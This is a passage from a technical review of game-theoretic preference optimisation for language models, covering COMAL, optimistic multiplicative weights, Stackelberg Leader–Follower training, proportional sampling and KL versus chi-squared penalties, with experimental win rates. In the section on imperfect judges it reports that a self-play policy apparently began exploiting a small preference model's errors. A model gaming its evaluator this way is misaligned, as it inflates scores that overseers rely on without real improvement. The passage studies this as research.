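The researchers also trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. COMAL shared INPO's first two passes and then moved the reference. Its best checkpoint won 51.3 per cent of comparisons against the best checkpoint of one INPO run and 55.2 per cent against that of another. With about 800 test prompts, sampling error is around 3.5 points, so the 51.3 per cent result is compatible with a tie. The researchers also cut the step size to a fifth of its previous value when they moved the reference, which may explain part of the gain. A 2026 conference version adds tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct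 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

COMAL solves a whole game in each round. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* studies a method that needs no inner game or reference policy. It starts from multiplicative weights, which is online mirror descent without the KL penalty. On its own, multiplicative weights spirals outwards in a cycle. The optimistic version first takes a provisional step, assuming the next win rates will equal the last ones. It then measures win rates against the provisional policy and uses them for the real step. This corrects the path much as EGPO's trial step does, but each update needs only one new set of win rates.

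The paper proves that, after an initial period, each update shrinks the current policy's divergence from a von Neumann winner by at least a constant factor. The proof requires a step size below 1 and again assumes a winner that includes every response. If there are several winners, the method converges to the one closest to the starting policy. If it starts from the reference policy, it therefore converges to the same policy that the regularised winner approaches as β falls to zero.

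The paper criticises regularised methods for leaving an unavoidable bias in the original game. A smaller β reduces this bias but slows convergence. To reach a duality gap of δ in the original game, EGPO needs on the order of 1/δ updates, while the optimistic method needs on the order of log(1/δ).

The guaranteed rate can be very small because it is proportional to ε³, where ε is the smallest probability the winner assigns to any response. For 50 responses and ε = 0.01, ε³ is 10^(−6), much larger than the corresponding factor of about e^(−1174) in an earlier theorem. But ε can't exceed 1/N for N responses, so with a million possible texts ε³ is at most 10^(−18).

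### When the judge is wrong

The main reason to keep the penalty is that the judge defining the game is imperfect. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly prefers a garbled text to everything else. That text is the Condorcet winner of the judge's game, so the unpenalised winner always produces it. Liu and colleagues allow only texts that the starting model can produce, but this excludes little because a language model gives almost any text some positive probability. If the reference produces the garbled text once in a million samples and all other texts tie, the regularised winner at β = 0.1 produces it only about 150 times in a million.

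Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, provide some evidence that penalising departures from the original reference policy matters. They ran Self-Play Preference Optimization, which has no such penalty, on the language model Mistral-7B for nine rounds, with PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the judge. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked in the third round, and adding a KL penalty raised them. Tang and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit PairRM's errors.

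Unpenalised self-play can also get worse by cycling between policies, even with a perfect judge. In the COMAL experiment, the same judge supplied the training labels and the test results, so errors in the judge can't explain why INPO's win rates fell after the fifth pass. To tell cycling from judge error, researchers could track scores from the training judge and a separate judge during training, and see whether the training judge's scores keep rising while the other's fall.

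The defence also depends on β. At β = 0.01, the regularised winner produces the garbled text almost every time, as the unpenalised winner does. Many language-model experiments use even smaller values, so any protection they have must come from early stopping or small steps.

### One policy commits first

Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play. In their game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a Leader produces a response y, and a Follower sees it before producing y'. The Leader's policy π and the Follower's policy ω solve

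max over π, min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y') + β_F·KL(ω, ω_ref)] − β_L·KL(π, π_ref),

where the Follower's policy and its penalty depend on y. For a given y, the Follower simply maximises a win rate against a known opponent, so

ω(y' given y) ∝ ω_ref(y' given y)·exp(P(y' ≻ y)/β_F).

The Leader's policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β_L), where r(y) is the average win rate of y against these replies. Unlike the win rates in the equilibrium equation, r(y) doesn't depend on the Leader's own policy, so the solution is unique and has an explicit formula.

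Without penalties, the Leader picks the response whose worst win rate is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Preferences form a cycle if, for example, 40 per cent of raters rank y₁ over y₂ over y₃, 35 per cent rank y₂ over y₃ over y₁, and 25 per cent rank y₃ over y₁ over y₂. The worst win rates are then 0.40 for y₁, 0.35 for y₂ and 0.25 for y₃, so the Leader always gives y₁ and the Follower answers with y₃. The von Neumann winner instead randomises over y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

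Without penalties, the Leader gives two users who ask the same question the same first answer, which is an advantage in applications where random variation is undesirable. But its guarantee is weaker, because 60 per cent of raters prefer y₃ to the Leader's answer, whereas no response beats the von Neumann winner more than half the time. Penalties make the Leader random too. With a uniform reference and both penalty weights at 0.1, its probabilities are 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, compared with 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 for the regularised winner at β = 0.1.

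### Asking for a better answer

The Follower is also useful after training, because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. If the three groups are equally large, independent samples from the von Neumann winner include a user's favourite 56 per cent of the time after two draws and 70 per cent after three. The Follower raises these figures to 67 and 100 per cent because it always moves to the response that beats the last one.

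This works because the Follower moves around the cycle. But if 51 per cent of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the Leader gives y₁, and an unpenalised Follower can do no better than repeat it. A user from the other 49 per cent would never see y₂. Asking the Follower for a different answer would serve that user better than asking for one the average rater prefers.

Pásztor and colleagues trained one model for both roles, with an instruction to improve the previous answer in the Follower's prompt. They compared it with Nash-MD-PG, using the five-attribute judge whose preferences often formed cycles. The table gives win rates for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

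| Parameters | Leader against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against its own Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The results for the smallest model support the method well. Its Follower also improved on Nash-MD-PG's answers 60.0 per cent of the time, whereas Nash-MD-PG prompted to revise its own answers won only 49.3 per cent of comparisons with the originals, so training the Follower adds something that prompting alone does not. For the larger models, however, the Follower needs two answers to match Nash-MD-PG's first. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped, and that giving the Follower's loss less weight might help the Leader.

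A larger test used an eight-billion-parameter Llama-based model. Its length-adjusted score from the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge rose from 8.8 per cent to 35.0 per cent for the Leader's first answer and 44.6 per cent for the Follower's second answer. The Leader did better on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, scoring 71.7 per cent to the Follower's 61.9 per cent. The test didn't include a Nash-trained model, so it doesn't show which target is better.

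### A majority of 51 per cent

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that the von Neumann winner can put all its probability on a response that only a narrow majority prefers. If y₁ and y₂ are the only responses and 51 per cent of raters prefer y₁, it never gives y₂. Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first.

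The regularised winner looks much closer to this ideal. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, it gives y₁ only 52.5 per cent, but the resemblance doesn't extend to larger majorities:

| Raters who prefer y₁ | Von Neumann winner | Regularised winner, β = 0.1 | Regularised winner, β = 0.01 | Proportional policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 60% |
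| 90% | 100% | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The mild result in the first row comes from β and the uniform reference, not from the number of supporters. If the reference gave y₁ a probability of 10 per cent, the regularised winner at β = 0.1 would give it 10.9 per cent, even though a majority prefers it. A developer who wants shares proportional to support therefore can't rely on the penalty to provide them.

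Kim and colleagues propose a rule for estimating the share of people who rank each response first from pairwise data. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so this share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate, u. The rule gives each response a probability proportional to u. In the colour example, u is 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly, as it does in the 40–35–25 cycle.

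In general, pairwise data don't determine the shares. If half the raters rank y₁ over y₂ over y₃ and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half rank y₂ over y₁ over y₃ and the other half rank them in reverse, although y₁ is then nobody's first choice. The rule gives each response a third in both cases, so groups that make up half the population get only a third of the responses. Kim and colleagues prove that, with N responses, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/N of its proportional share.

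That guarantee is weak because there are so many possible texts, and near-duplicates weaken it further. If the list of colours contains three extra copies of blue and raters choose evenly between copies, each copy has u = 0.5. Red's probability then falls from 0.40 to 0.17, while the von Neumann winner still gives all its probability to blue and its copies.

Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, since giving all the probability to a Condorcet winner leaves none for the responses other groups prefer. Kim and colleagues therefore add a sharpness parameter s (which they call β) and make each response's probability proportional to u·exp(s·u). At s = 0 this is the proportional rule. As s grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest worst-case win rate, which is the unpenalised Leader's choice in the Stackelberg game.

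In a test on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the rule without sharpening gave the worst-served group 49 per cent of its proportional share, while reward maximisation and the von Neumann winner each left at least one group with nothing. The proportional policy beat a random choice of film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the von Neumann winner.

The difference was smaller for language models. On questions about answer style, the worst-served group got 50 per cent of its share under the rule and 38 per cent under DPO. On questions about expertise, it got 14 per cent under the rule and 13 per cent under DPO. The DPO model's KL penalty may already have preserved some variety.

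Whether proportional sampling is desirable depends on what people disagree about. If 90 per cent of users want y₁, 10 per cent want y₂, and each receives one answer, a proportional policy satisfies 82 per cent of them on average, whereas always giving y₁ satisfies 90 per cent. If y₂ is a factual error, there is no good reason to produce it a tenth of the time. The case for proportional sampling is stronger in matters of taste or politics, where a model that always gives the majority's answer could make a minority's view disappear.

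### Penalties other than KL

A developer can also keep the regularised game but change how it measures departures from the reference policy. The usual penalty is KL(π, π_ref), which Tang and colleagues call reverse KL. They compare it with forward KL, which swaps the two policies, and with the chi-squared divergence, Σ(π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y). They prove that the game has a unique equilibrium for a general class of convex penalties.

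The best responses explain how these penalties differ. Under chi-squared, a response's probability grows linearly with its win rate, by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 that is 6, compared with 22,000 under reverse KL. Forward KL sets no useful upper limit but keeps every response at no less than β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. For the garbled text, the equilibrium probabilities are:

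| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.015% | over 99.9% |
| Forward KL | 80% | 98% |
| Chi-squared | 0.00035% | 0.0026% |

Chi-squared protects much better against this kind of error, even at a small β, but it would suppress an excellent but rare answer just as strongly. Forward KL preserves variety in the reference's ordinary responses but does almost nothing to stop the garbled text.

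In practice, Tang and colleagues add the chosen penalty to the loss of Self-Play Preference Optimization and tune its weight. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower value means more variety. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores were as follows:

| Penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
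| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL alone accounts for most of the improvement. Forward KL made responses shorter, which helps on a length-adjusted benchmark, but a stronger forward penalty alone lowered the win rate. Reverse KL alone worked best on both Llama-3-8B, where it raised the score from 38.8 to 43.7 per cent, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where it raised the score from 50.5 to 51.8 per cent. The penalties were tuned but the unpenalised baseline used default settings, so part of each gain may come from tuning.
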